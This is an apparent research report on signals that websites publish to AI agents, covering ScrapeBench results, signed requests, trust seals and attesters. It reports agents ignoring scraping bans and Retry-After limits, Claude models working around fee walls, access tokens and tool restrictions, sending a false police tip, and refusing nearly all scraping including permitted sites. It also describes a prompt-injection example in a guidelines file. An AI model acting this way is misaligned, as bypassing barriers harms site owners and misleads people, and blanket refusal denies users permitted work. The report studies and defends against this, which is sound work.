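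The promise of less blocking also depends on whether a site can recognise a compliant agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that sites find it harder to tell agents from people now that agents can use ordinary browsers. Research cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which presents a test of how online shops treat agents, found that agents can still be recognised by their behaviour, but that CAPTCHAs and similar challenges don't reliably stop them. Even a site that recognises an agent can't always tell whether it has kept to the limits. The recipe site's owner can see an eleventh comment within the hour or a click on a forbidden button, but an order that a person approved looks the same as one that nobody approved.

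Adoption also faces a deadlock at the start, much like the one that held back P3P. Developers gain nothing by reading the file until sites reward them for it, and sites have no reason to relax their blocking until many agents comply. Default support in libraries could break the deadlock, but a library that doesn't click a button may look broken if a rival library does.

### Agents that read the rules and broke them

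In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested a simpler limit, a ban on scraping (automatically collecting a site's content). They gave six AI models a tool for fetching pages and told each to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites, all of which prohibited scraping in robots.txt, their terms of service or both. An agent counted as complying if it fetched only the rules.

The researchers varied the prompt. The table gives the share of sites on which each model complied under four of the eight versions.

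| Model | Plain request | Links to the rules | Text of the rules and a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near zero | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near zero | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near zero | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near zero | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

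Failure to read the rules doesn't explain the low scores. When the prompt contained links, GPT-5.2 fetched robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, yet it complied on only 14% of the sites.

The benchmark is harsh, however, on agents that follow only robots.txt. On 1,024 of the sites, only the terms of service prohibited scraping, so such an agent would have scored 37% even if it followed robots.txt perfectly. Many agents seem to have relied on robots.txt alone. In 535 of the 1,260 violations that Imperial and colleagues examined, the agent gave a reason, and about 70% of those reasons were that robots.txt allowed the visit.

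But GPT-5.2 scored well below 37% when it had the links, so it must have fetched pages from at least 371 of the 602 sites whose robots.txt the researchers counted as a ban. Some of those files may name only particular crawlers, such as ClaudeBot, in which case the ban arguably doesn't apply to another company's model.

The forbidden act was also trivial, since anyone can open a landing page in a browser. A model that ignores a ban on fetching one page might still respect a ban on deleting an account, and the benchmark can't show whether it would. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

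People did better than most of the models when given the plain request, though not by much after accounting for their general caution. Imperial and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to press a button that would scrape each site. They declined on 48.9% of the sites that prohibited scraping, but also on 38.9% of those that didn't.

Rate limits have not worked well either. When a server is overloaded, it can reply with an error and a Retry-After header, which gives the time to wait before trying again. Chen and colleagues sent this header to the fetchers of several AI services, and none waited as asked. When a page returned a server error, OpenAI's fetcher sent between three and eight requests for a single question, and xAI's sent between five and seven, some at the same time. Anthropic's sent one and did not try again. Obeying Retry-After is voluntary, as is obeying a rate limit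 in agent-permissions.json. Developers would have to write code to respect the new limit, which they apparently haven't done for Retry-After, a much older signal.

### Claude works around restrictions

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The actions included submitting a sensitive form and reaching data that a site kept behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

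Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In another case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

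Anthropic says it is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software works reliably. The disclosure shows that Claude can behave this way, but it doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred.

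These cases give reason to doubt that agents will keep to voluntary limits, because several of the restrictions were actual barriers, and a model that gets past a barrier to finish its task has no obvious reason to stop at a request. However, a model may mistake an unexplained barrier for a technical fault, as webmasters did when Internet Explorer blocked their cookies, and might still obey a written rule because it makes the owner's objection clear. ScrapeBench only partly supports this, since compliance rose sharply when the prompt contained the rules but stayed low when the model had to fetch them.

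In one group of cases in the disclosure, Claude got around limits in the tool it was using to fetch pages. A check in the driver that blocks a click is the same kind of limit, so it will work only if the agent has no other way to perform the action.

### When the user and the site disagree

Suppose a woman tells her agent to cancel her subscription to the recipe site, but the site's owner has put the "no-agent" label on the cancel button. Another user tells an agent to post an advertisement under 200 recipes, although the site allows only ten comments an hour. Most people would probably side with the first user and against the second, but the driver would enforce both rules.

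*Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, and that sites should limit how fast agents act instead of blocking them. This fits the intuitions above, since the woman's agent may click the button because she could click it herself, while the advertiser still has to respect the limit.

The principle works less well when requests that are reasonable individually do harm together. A restaurant can cope with people who book a table and sometimes cancel. If 10,000 agents each reserve a table in case their users feel like going out, no agent has exceeded a rate limit and no user has done anything unusual, but the restaurant can't rely on its bookings. Its owner has a good reason to require a person to confirm each booking an agent makes, even if people who book for themselves don't have to confirm.

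Marro and colleagues leave the choice of rules to the site. They expect some users who run their own agents to tell them to ignore the file, but they think commercial providers will refuse such instructions to avoid being blocked and to protect their reputations. The law gives providers little guidance so far. Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon for its users, and a federal court in California ruled in the case in March 2026. An appeals court has since vacated that ruling and sent the case back, according to a citation in Imperial and colleagues.

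The prompt that told models to ignore the rules gives some evidence of how they handle such conflicts. Four of the six models mostly did what the user said. Claude refused on 99.7% of the sites that prohibited scraping, but also on 98.5% of the 269 sites that didn't, so it was reacting to the user's wording and not to the site's rules. Imperial and colleagues say this prompt reduced compliance for most models, which is true compared with the prompts that supplied the rules. But Claude, Gemini, GPT and Kimi all complied with the sites' rules more often under this prompt than under the plain request, perhaps because the word "ignore" indicated that there were rules to follow.

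### Can a site restrict an agent without steering it?

A hostile site can use its guidelines file for prompt injection. For example, the owner of a fake shop could write that agents "MUST" enter the user's home address before viewing prices. But a model that ignores every instruction in the file will also ignore the legitimate ones. Marro and colleagues recommend treating the file as untrusted text, keeping its rules separate from the user's task, and limiting which parts of it can influence important actions.

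A stricter version of this idea is that an agent may accept restrictions from a site but never new goals. The site's file may remove actions from the set that the user's task and the developer's own safety rules permit, but it may not add any. "Do not send direct messages" is acceptable under this rule, and so is an example from Marro and colleagues, that agents creating an account must add "_bot" to the username. The second example only rules out usernames without "_bot", even though it is worded as a command, and an agent that doesn't need an account can ignore it. The demand for a home address is not acceptable if the user only asked about prices, because it would add an action that the task doesn't permit.

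Ordinary code can read the rules on permitted and forbidden clicks, so the language model never has to see the site's text. A developer worried about prompt injection could support these rules and leave out the guidelines, but the agent would then ignore limits that can only be expressed in English.

A site can steer an agent by forbidding some of its options. If an airline forbids agents to click "No insurance", an agent that must buy a ticket and obeys the rule will buy the insurance too. Agents therefore need permission to stop and tell the user what the site has forbidden, and no site should be able to take that permission away. Stopping may be difficult for models that tend to look for a way to finish the task.

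The API pointer doesn't fit the idea at all, because it sends the agent to a new address and may offer new tools, whose descriptions the model will read. An agent can refuse any interface outside the site's own domain, but this would exclude the interfaces that many honest sites rent from other companies, and it wouldn't stop an intruder who controls the site's server, who could host a malicious interface there.

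## Which design and institutional features would make safety declarations reliable?

A safety declaration becomes reliable when a false one is easy to expose and hurts its publisher more than it helps. A better file format can make lies easier to expose and honest mistakes rarer, but the penalty has to come from outside the file. An attester can withdraw its approval, an agent's developer can steer users elsewhere, or a regulator can impose a fine. Nobody seems to have tested these features on safety declarations for AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from older signals.

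### Changes to the file itself

A vague claim fails because the site and the agent can understand it differently. A narrow claim names one property, such as a shop's returns page having the same text for people and agents, and a way to test it. Users seemed to take TRUSTe's privacy seal as a sign of good business practices in general, but it set no limit on how much email a certified site could send. In a test described in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), one address given to Maxmoolah.com, a certified site, drew 485 messages a week. Narrow claims tell an agent less, and a dishonest owner can make a true claim about one page and put hidden instructions on another. An agent should therefore apply each claim only to the pages it names.

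Expiry dates keep agents from relying on old claims that may no longer be true, because an agent treats an expired file as if it didn't exist. With security.txt, many Dutch municipalities let their files lapse, and some owners avoid renewal by setting a date decades away. Agents could ignore any file whose expiry date is more than 90 days away. Owners could still renew the date by script without checking anything, so renewal should require somebody to repeat the test behind the claim.

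Agents should not treat a missing or broken file as a reason to trust a site. Internet Explorer accepted nonsense P3P policies because it ignored unknown tokens. Fane also tells agents to ignore unknown fields, but this is harmless as long as an absent field never counts in a site's favour. An ai-safety.txt file that an agent can't parse counts as missing, so an honest owner whose file contains a typing error loses the benefit of it. An intruder can exploit this rule by deleting a file that contains a warning, so an agent's ordinary level of caution has to be safe without the warning.

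False reassurance does the most damage, and an agent can avoid it by letting declarations only increase its caution:

caution applied = the higher of the agent's own level and the level the site's declaration calls for

Agents could follow a rule that a site's declaration can make them more cautious but never less. Suppose an agent uses level 2 for unknown sites and level 3, at which it asks the user before every action, for dangerous ones. A site's warning about unreviewed comments would move the agent to level 3, but a declaration that the site is safe would leave it at level 2. The rule follows the same reasoning as the Model Context Protocol's advice on tool labels, though no published test shows how much harm it prevents. A serious drawback is that site owners have little reason to publish declarations that can only make agents warier. Owners could also put warnings on every page to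 protect themselves from lawsuits, and agents would then learn nothing from them.

A signature can show that a file belongs to a site and that nobody has altered it since the owner signed it, but not that the owner's claims are true. If the owner keeps the signing key on another computer, the signature protects the file even from an intruder on the server. The owner can also sign the site's name along with the claims, so that nobody can reuse the file elsewhere. As with security.txt, the agent must already have the right key from another source. Owners also lose keys, and those with small sites may find this harder to deal with than the attacks.

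Detecting cloaking requires comparing the pages that people and agents receive. An agent's own test is weak because the site may recognise the agent, so a better test would run at unannounced times from many ordinary network addresses. Browser makers could also ask volunteers to share a short code computed from each page's text, though pages that show a person's account or basket would have to be left out. The comparison often won't be possible, however. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports sending two programs that openly identified themselves to 555 merchants' sites, and neither could read the home page at 105 of them (18.9%). Among the 35 travel sites, the share was 43%. A site that openly refuses an agent isn't cloaking, but the refusal leaves no page to compare with the one people receive.

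### Web Bot Auth: agents that sign their requests

Websites have the opposite problem, because they can't rely on user-agent strings to tell which agents are visiting them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that agents sign their requests, a scheme known as Web Bot Auth.

The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a well-known location on its own site. When the agent asks the recipe site for a page, it adds three headers:

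```
GET /cakes/christmas HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=1796428800; expires=1796429100;
  keyid="ba3e64=="; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=abc==
```

The Signature-Agent line gives the location of the operator's public key. Signature-Input lists what the agent has signed, which here is the recipe site's host name ("@authority") and the Signature-Agent line. It also gives the times when the signature becomes valid and expires, in seconds since 1970. This signature is valid for five minutes. The last line is the signature. Both the signature and the key's identifier are shortened here.

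The recipe site's server checks the signature against the public key published at agent.example, fetching the key if it has no recent copy. A valid signature shows that someone holding the matching private key signed the request. The server can then admit, slow down or block requests from agent.example, as it might now do with requests from a network address.

Meunier and Major caution that a valid signature doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether its user authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again at a new one.

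Anyone who gets hold of the request in the example can also reuse its signature at the recipe site until it expires, even for a different page. An agent can prevent most of this reuse by signing the path and the type of request as well. If it places an order, it should also sign a digest (a short code computed from the order's contents), because otherwise the signature doesn't cover what it is buying. These additions are optional. The operator also can't revoke a stolen key quickly. It can remove the key from its site, but each server keeps accepting the key until that server next refreshes its copy.

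Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. An IETF working group adopted their draft on 1 September 2026. It is meant to become a standard, but the current version is only the group's first. The draft makes allowance for deployments that send an older form of the header, so some operators already sign requests. In *terms.txt*, Chowdhury (2026) found that checking a signature added only about 0.2 milliseconds per request on one processor core, in a laboratory setup without real internet traffic.

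Signing creates a privacy problem for people who run their own agents. If they always use the same key, websites can share records and track the agent from site to site. Using a new key for every site avoids this but prevents the agent from building a reputation. Meunier and Major advise operators to tie keys to a company or a role, not to a person, and they concede that people who want their agents to stay anonymous should use something else. They add that an unsigned request is not evidence of bad intent. But websites can still refuse unsigned requests, and if most large companies' agents sign theirs, refusing the rest will become an easy way to reduce unwanted traffic.

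Web Bot Auth could also make cloaking more precise. Meunier and Major list "providing different content to bots" among its uses, which can be innocent, as when a site sends bots a simpler page. But a hostile site could use the same signature to serve hidden instructions to one company's agent and to nobody else. When agents sign their requests, it is therefore more important that someone the site can't recognise fetches the same page and compares the two versions.

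### Why sites with a privacy seal were worse

Attestation is meant to solve the problem that only the site itself checks its claims, but the best-known attestation scheme for websites had the opposite of its intended effect.

Edelman compared about half a million popular sites with the list of sites that TRUSTe had certified in January 2006. To judge the sites, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited sites, entered a different email address in every form it found, and counted the messages that came back. The software also installed each site's downloads on a simulated computer and scanned for spyware.

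| | With TRUSTe's seal | Without the seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

A visitor who chose a site because it had the seal was more than twice as likely to land on an untrustworthy one. About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had the seal, against 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, a ratio of 2.2. By the odds rule from the ai-safety.txt example, any ratio above 1 means that a seal raises the odds that a site is untrustworthy. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

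Economists call this adverse selection. People who expect to crash are more eager to buy car insurance, so an insurer that can't tell drivers apart attracts the risky ones. Similarly, a company with something to hide may gain a lot from a seal, which adds little for a shop that everybody already trusts. One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that could install itself without permission and disguise itself as a printer driver. If the certifier checks too little to turn such companies away, they will be overrepresented among its customers.

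The seal kept its value for a while because its first members were respectable. Judged by their later behaviour, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that users were slow to notice the change, so later applicants benefited from the early members' reputation.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both could be true without contradicting Edelman, because the applicants who passed might still be worse than the sites that never applied. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman, measured spam and spyware, whereas TRUSTe certified privacy practices. The study therefore shows that users were mistaken to take the seal as a sign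 of safety, but not that TRUSTe's members broke its rules.

BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme run by the American Better Business Bureaus, may have done better. It required applicants to belong to a local bureau and examined them in more detail. Of the 287 sites with its privacy seal, 3 (1.0%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and closed to new applicants after issuing 631 certificates.

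### What an attester of safety claims would need

TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year, so it lost a customer each time it refused to certify one. An attester of AI safety claims would be more independent if agent developers paid it, since they are harmed when it approves a hostile site. Alternatively, developers could collect the fees from sites and assign each site to an attester at random, so that owners couldn't shop around for a lenient one. Under either arrangement, a developer that also runs a shopping service might press the attester to be hard on rival shops.

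The attester would have to test sites itself, repeatedly and without warning. TRUSTe relied mostly on sites' own statements and on complaints from users. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, none of which led TRUSTe to require any member to make a change. The FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013. AI safety claims would need to be audited much more often than once a year, because a single new comment can make a safe page unsafe. People could not carefully review most of the web that often, as BBBOnLine's backlog suggests. Automated tests are affordable, but attackers can run the same tests and adjust their pages until they pass.

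An attester must also be able to withdraw its approval quickly. TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. Relying on agents to check a list of withdrawn approvals is risky because an attacker may be able to block the check. It would be safer for each approval to expire after a day unless the attester renews it. If an attester's computers then failed for a day, every honest site it had approved would lose its approval, but this would matter less if agents treated a missing approval only as a reason for ordinary caution.

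Finally, the attester has to lose something when it is wrong. TRUSTe's terms forbade users from relying on its certifications. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable if they fall short of a reasonable standard of care.

A made-up example shows how much liability that might take. An attester charges each applicant $500 whatever the outcome, a proper review costs $400, and 2% of applicants are hostile. Skipping reviews saves $400 per applicant, so it is profitable unless each hostile site that gets through costs the attester more than $20,000 on average. If victims win damages over only one such site in ten, the average award has to exceed $200,000 to make skipping reviews unprofitable. TRUSTe settled the FTC's case for a total of $200,000, without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). That is less than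 $200 for each review it allegedly skipped.

Strict liability would lead attesters to refuse unusual or small sites to limit their risk. They might also write their findings so narrowly that no customer could prove them wrong.

### Who would run the registry?

Fane's sample file links to a record at "registry.example.org", which is a placeholder. The draft doesn't name a registry operator or say how one would qualify.

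Several kinds of organisation could do the work. Security companies have the skills, but they would probably charge the sites they certify. Cloudflare already sees the traffic of a large part of the web, but those sites are its customers too. The big AI companies have the strongest interest in keeping their agents safe, though each would be judging sites that compete with its other products. A public body would be more neutral, but would have authority in only one country and might take years to set up.

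A single registry would also show its operator which sites people visit if their agents queried it about every site before opening a page. Sites could avoid this by fetching the attester's signed record each day and sending it to agents with the page. Agents could then check the signature and date without contacting the attester.

The most practical arrangement is probably one like the system browsers use for HTTPS certificates. Several attesters would compete, and each agent developer would keep a list of those it accepts. The attesters would publish every approval in a public log so that outsiders could spot bad ones. Competition might lower standards as sites looked for the most lenient attester, so developers would have to be willing to drop an attester even if other companies' customers still depended on it.

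### Agents that act on declarations by default

A declaration has no effect if agents don't read it, and most of the hosts tested with the Model Context Protocol did not use safety labels. Agent developers and browser makers can fix this by building in checks and leaving them on. Ordinary code in the agent would fetch the declaration, discard it if it had expired or its signature was wrong, and make the agent more cautious where the site requested it. The code would also compare the site's testable claims with what the agent received.

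The adoption of ads.txt and HTTPS suggests that such defaults can change what a large share of websites do, though Google backed both and both had some independent support. For the developer, the drawbacks are an extra request per site and more interruptions for users, who may switch to an agent that asks fewer questions if they get too many.

A default is dangerous if it rewards sites merely for making a declaration. If an agent preferred any shop whose file contained the right statements, shops would copy the file from one another, as they copied P3P policies. A developer can reduce this temptation by rewarding a claim only when someone other than the site has confirmed it. For instance, an agent could skip its own comparison of a shop's pages if an attester it trusts had compared them that day. Such a reward conflicts with the rule that declarations may only increase caution, unless the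 developer applies that rule only to the site's own declarations and lets an attester's confirmation save the agent some work.

### Cloudflare's default, and what became of it

Networks that stand between websites and their visitors can enforce an owner's refusal by not delivering the page, even to crawlers that ignore requests. In July 2026, *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, announced new settings that let all Cloudflare customers allow or block three kinds of program, which Cloudflare calls Search, Agent and Training. Agent covers both user-initiated fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, and assistants that operate a browser for someone.

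From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare planned to block Agent and Training programs by default on new customers' pages that carry advertisements, while allowing Search. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner wants a person to see the page. *Get In, Decide, Prove* mentions a large network that now has this default.

The plan was to give a crawler with several purposes the strictest treatment that applied to any of them. Site owners who blocked training would therefore also have blocked Googlebot and risked their place in Google's results. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by late August the plan distinguished between crawlers whose operators were open about their purposes and those whose operators weren't.

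On 15 September, Cloudflare replaced its planned block on Googlebot with a setting called Disallow AI Training, which lets crawlers such as Googlebot keep accessing pages for search but asks them not to train on those pages. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple honour training opt-outs and that support from Microsoft's Bing was still pending. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes the arrangement as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft that includes an "Accountable" designation for crawlers. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that about 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and that, for these crawlers, the blocks became a rule in robots.txt. Bing plans to follow this rule from early 2027.

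The largest search companies, then, were again subject only to a voluntary signal. Cloudflare may have got what it wanted, since Microsoft promised to follow a rule that Bing hadn't supported. But the episode also shows the limits of a gatekeeper's power. Chowdhury cites Cloudflare figures that attribute roughly 88% of sites' referral visitors to Google, so few site owners could have kept Googlebot blocked for long. A small company that runs one crawler for both search and training doesn't have this protection against being blocked.

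Cloudflare can also punish dishonest bot operators. It gives the label "Verified" to bots whose operators represent themselves honestly and don't abuse their access, and it blocks unverified bots by default. Lee and Becker say that a bot caught abusing an owner's stated preferences about reuse will lose the label, and with it access to the more than 20% of web domains that use Cloudflare. That is a large loss, but Cloudflare can impose it only on bots it can identify. A fetcher that poses as a person's browser has no label to lose. Blocking honest agents by default on pages with advertisements gives operators another reason to disguise their bots this way.

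### Paid access and signed receipts

Charging for access gives an honest agent something that a disguised one can't get. In July 2025 Cloudflare began a private trial of Pay Per Crawl, in which an owner can set a price for each crawler. Chowdhury's proposal would let any site do this without Cloudflare, through a file called terms.txt. The recipe site's file might contain:

```
Terms-Id: 2026-12-01
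Path: /cakes/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search allow
Purpose: agent allow use=reference
Purpose: train-ai charge 0.002 USD/request
Purpose: archive allow use=full
```

At $0.002 a page, a training crawler would pay $2,000 for a million pages. The crawler signs each request with Web Bot Auth and states its purpose in the signed part. If it hasn't paid, the server answers with the code 402, "Payment Required", and the price. The crawler then sends a payment voucher, and the server returns the page with a signed receipt. The receipt records who asked for which page, when, for what purpose and under which version of the terms. The server adds each receipt to a log in which every entry depends on the one before, so nobody can later remove an entry without detection.

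Chowdhury built a working version in about 600 lines of code. A paid request took about 0.65 milliseconds longer than an ordinary one. No site has tried it with real traffic, and Chowdhury lists results that would count against the idea, such as crawlers behaving no differently after a year.

The scheme can stop a crawler from taking a protected page without a signature or a payment. It can't verify the crawler's stated purpose or control what happens to the text afterwards. An AI company could request pages for free by declaring the purpose as "search", then train on them. The receipts would record what the company had promised, which would help an owner who found other evidence of training. A company could also avoid the exchange by fetching pages unsigned, since the file above lets anyone do that.

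Receipts could also protect agents' users. In the introduction to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, an agent has to decide whether to book a resort, and the only record of the terms it saw is its own. A receipt signed by the resort would be better evidence in a dispute. But Chowdhury's receipt doesn't include a digest of the page, so it would prove that the agent had visited the resort's rate page but not what the page said. Adding a digest would fix this if the agent also kept a copy of the page to compare with it.

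### Regulators and false declarations

A regulator can punish a false declaration as deception without a new law, as the FTC did when TRUSTe broke its promise to review its members every year. The same reasoning would apply to an attester that approves sites it never tested.

The fines for ignoring Global Privacy Control suggest that regulators will enforce a machine-readable signal when its legal meaning is clear, but that many companies still risk ignoring it. A narrow claim about prices would be easier to enforce than "AI-Safe: true". Like lawsuits by customers, the threat of fines would hardly deter criminals and might persuade cautious companies not to publish a safety declaration.

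### Power, exclusion and delay

Many of these features give more power to a few companies. Cloudflare's default sets the initial terms for every new site that joins, and employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the Web Bot Auth draft. Chowdhury objects that a publisher on Cloudflare's free plan gets tools for admitting and charging crawlers, while one that runs its own server gets only a text file. Open formats help because any server can check a signature or publish terms, but they don't help a site owner whose visitors nearly all come through one search engine or one company's agent.

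Small agents could lose access even if nobody intends it. A student can set up a signing key in an afternoon, but websites will have no record of the student's agent and may refuse it. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their trust system might not extend beyond users who are able to identify themselves, and that small sources of traffic need privacy. Archives face a similar problem. Chowdhury cites an audit of 14,000 domains by Longpre and colleagues, who warned that publishers trying to stop commercial AI crawlers also block archives and researchers, because robots.txt cannot distinguish between them. A separate purpose for archives, as in terms.txt, would let website owners admit them free of charge. Commercial crawlers could then claim to be archives, so owners would want a list of genuine ones, which somebody would have to maintain.

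Companies may also use declarations to delay regulation. According to Edelman, the companies that founded TRUSTe preferred private certification to the privacy rules that the FTC was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. EFF, which had helped to found TRUSTe, told the FTC that year that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. The FTC brought its case against TRUSTe 15 years later. A legislature considering rules for AI agents could guard against a repeat by setting a date to review the voluntary scheme and deciding beforehand what failure rate would trigger a law. Industry would have to supply the figures, which is a reasonable requirement in return for the delay.

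### One ai-safety.txt file, rewritten

The recipe site's present file declares the site safe, protected and consistent. A version that used the features above might read:

```
Version: 2
Site: https://example.com
Expires: 2027-01-04T00:00:00Z
Unreviewed: #comments, .ad-slot
Same-Text: /shop/, /returns
Contact: https://example.com/report-a-hole
Attestation: https://verifier.example/records/example.com
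Signature: key=9f2c; value=MEUCIQ...
```

The new fields are invented for this example, and no agent reads them.

| New line | What it replaces | What an agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Nothing | Uses the definitions that the owner used |
| Site | Nothing | Rejects the file if it is on any other site |
| Expires | Last-Verified | Ignores the file after this date, or if the date is more than 90 days away |
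| Unreviewed | AI-Safe | Treats text in the comments and advertisements as the words of strangers |
| Same-Text | Consistent-Rendering | Compares these pages with what a person receives, and reports a mismatch |
| Contact | Contact, unchanged | Gives its developer an address for reports |
| Attestation | Attestation, with stricter rules | Accepts only a record signed by an attester it trusts, less than a day old, that lists the tests and the owner's key |
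| Signature | Nothing | Checks it with that key, and treats a bad signature as no file |

The file no longer includes "AI-Safe: true" because nobody can test the owner's intentions. A warning replaces it. The warning uses selectors, the patterns also used in agent-permissions.json, to mark parts of a page, so the owner can keep comments below a recipe without moving them to another host name. The file also drops "Injection-Protected: true", without replacing it. If an attester has tested the site's pages on several agents, the results belong in the attester's record, with the date and the names of the agents.

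Same-Text covers only the shop and the returns page, where different text for agents could cost a customer money. The owner can promise this without worrying about the advertisements on the recipe pages.

If an intruder takes over the server and removes the Unreviewed line, the signature no longer matches, and the intruder can't sign the file again because the key isn't on the server. The agent then treats the file as missing. But the intruder can instead leave the file alone and add a hidden instruction to a recipe. The signature remains valid and every line in the file may still be true, so the agent needs its usual defences on that page too.

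An agent written for Fane's version would ignore the fields it didn't recognise and find only a contact and an attestation, so the new file would give it no false assurance.

The owner would have to sign the file every month and arrange for the tests, which is a lot of work for a site that sells cake tins. A hosting company could do most of this work for its customers. It couldn't truthfully declare that they had reviewed their pages, but it could fill in the Unreviewed line in every customer's file, because its own template puts the comments on the page.
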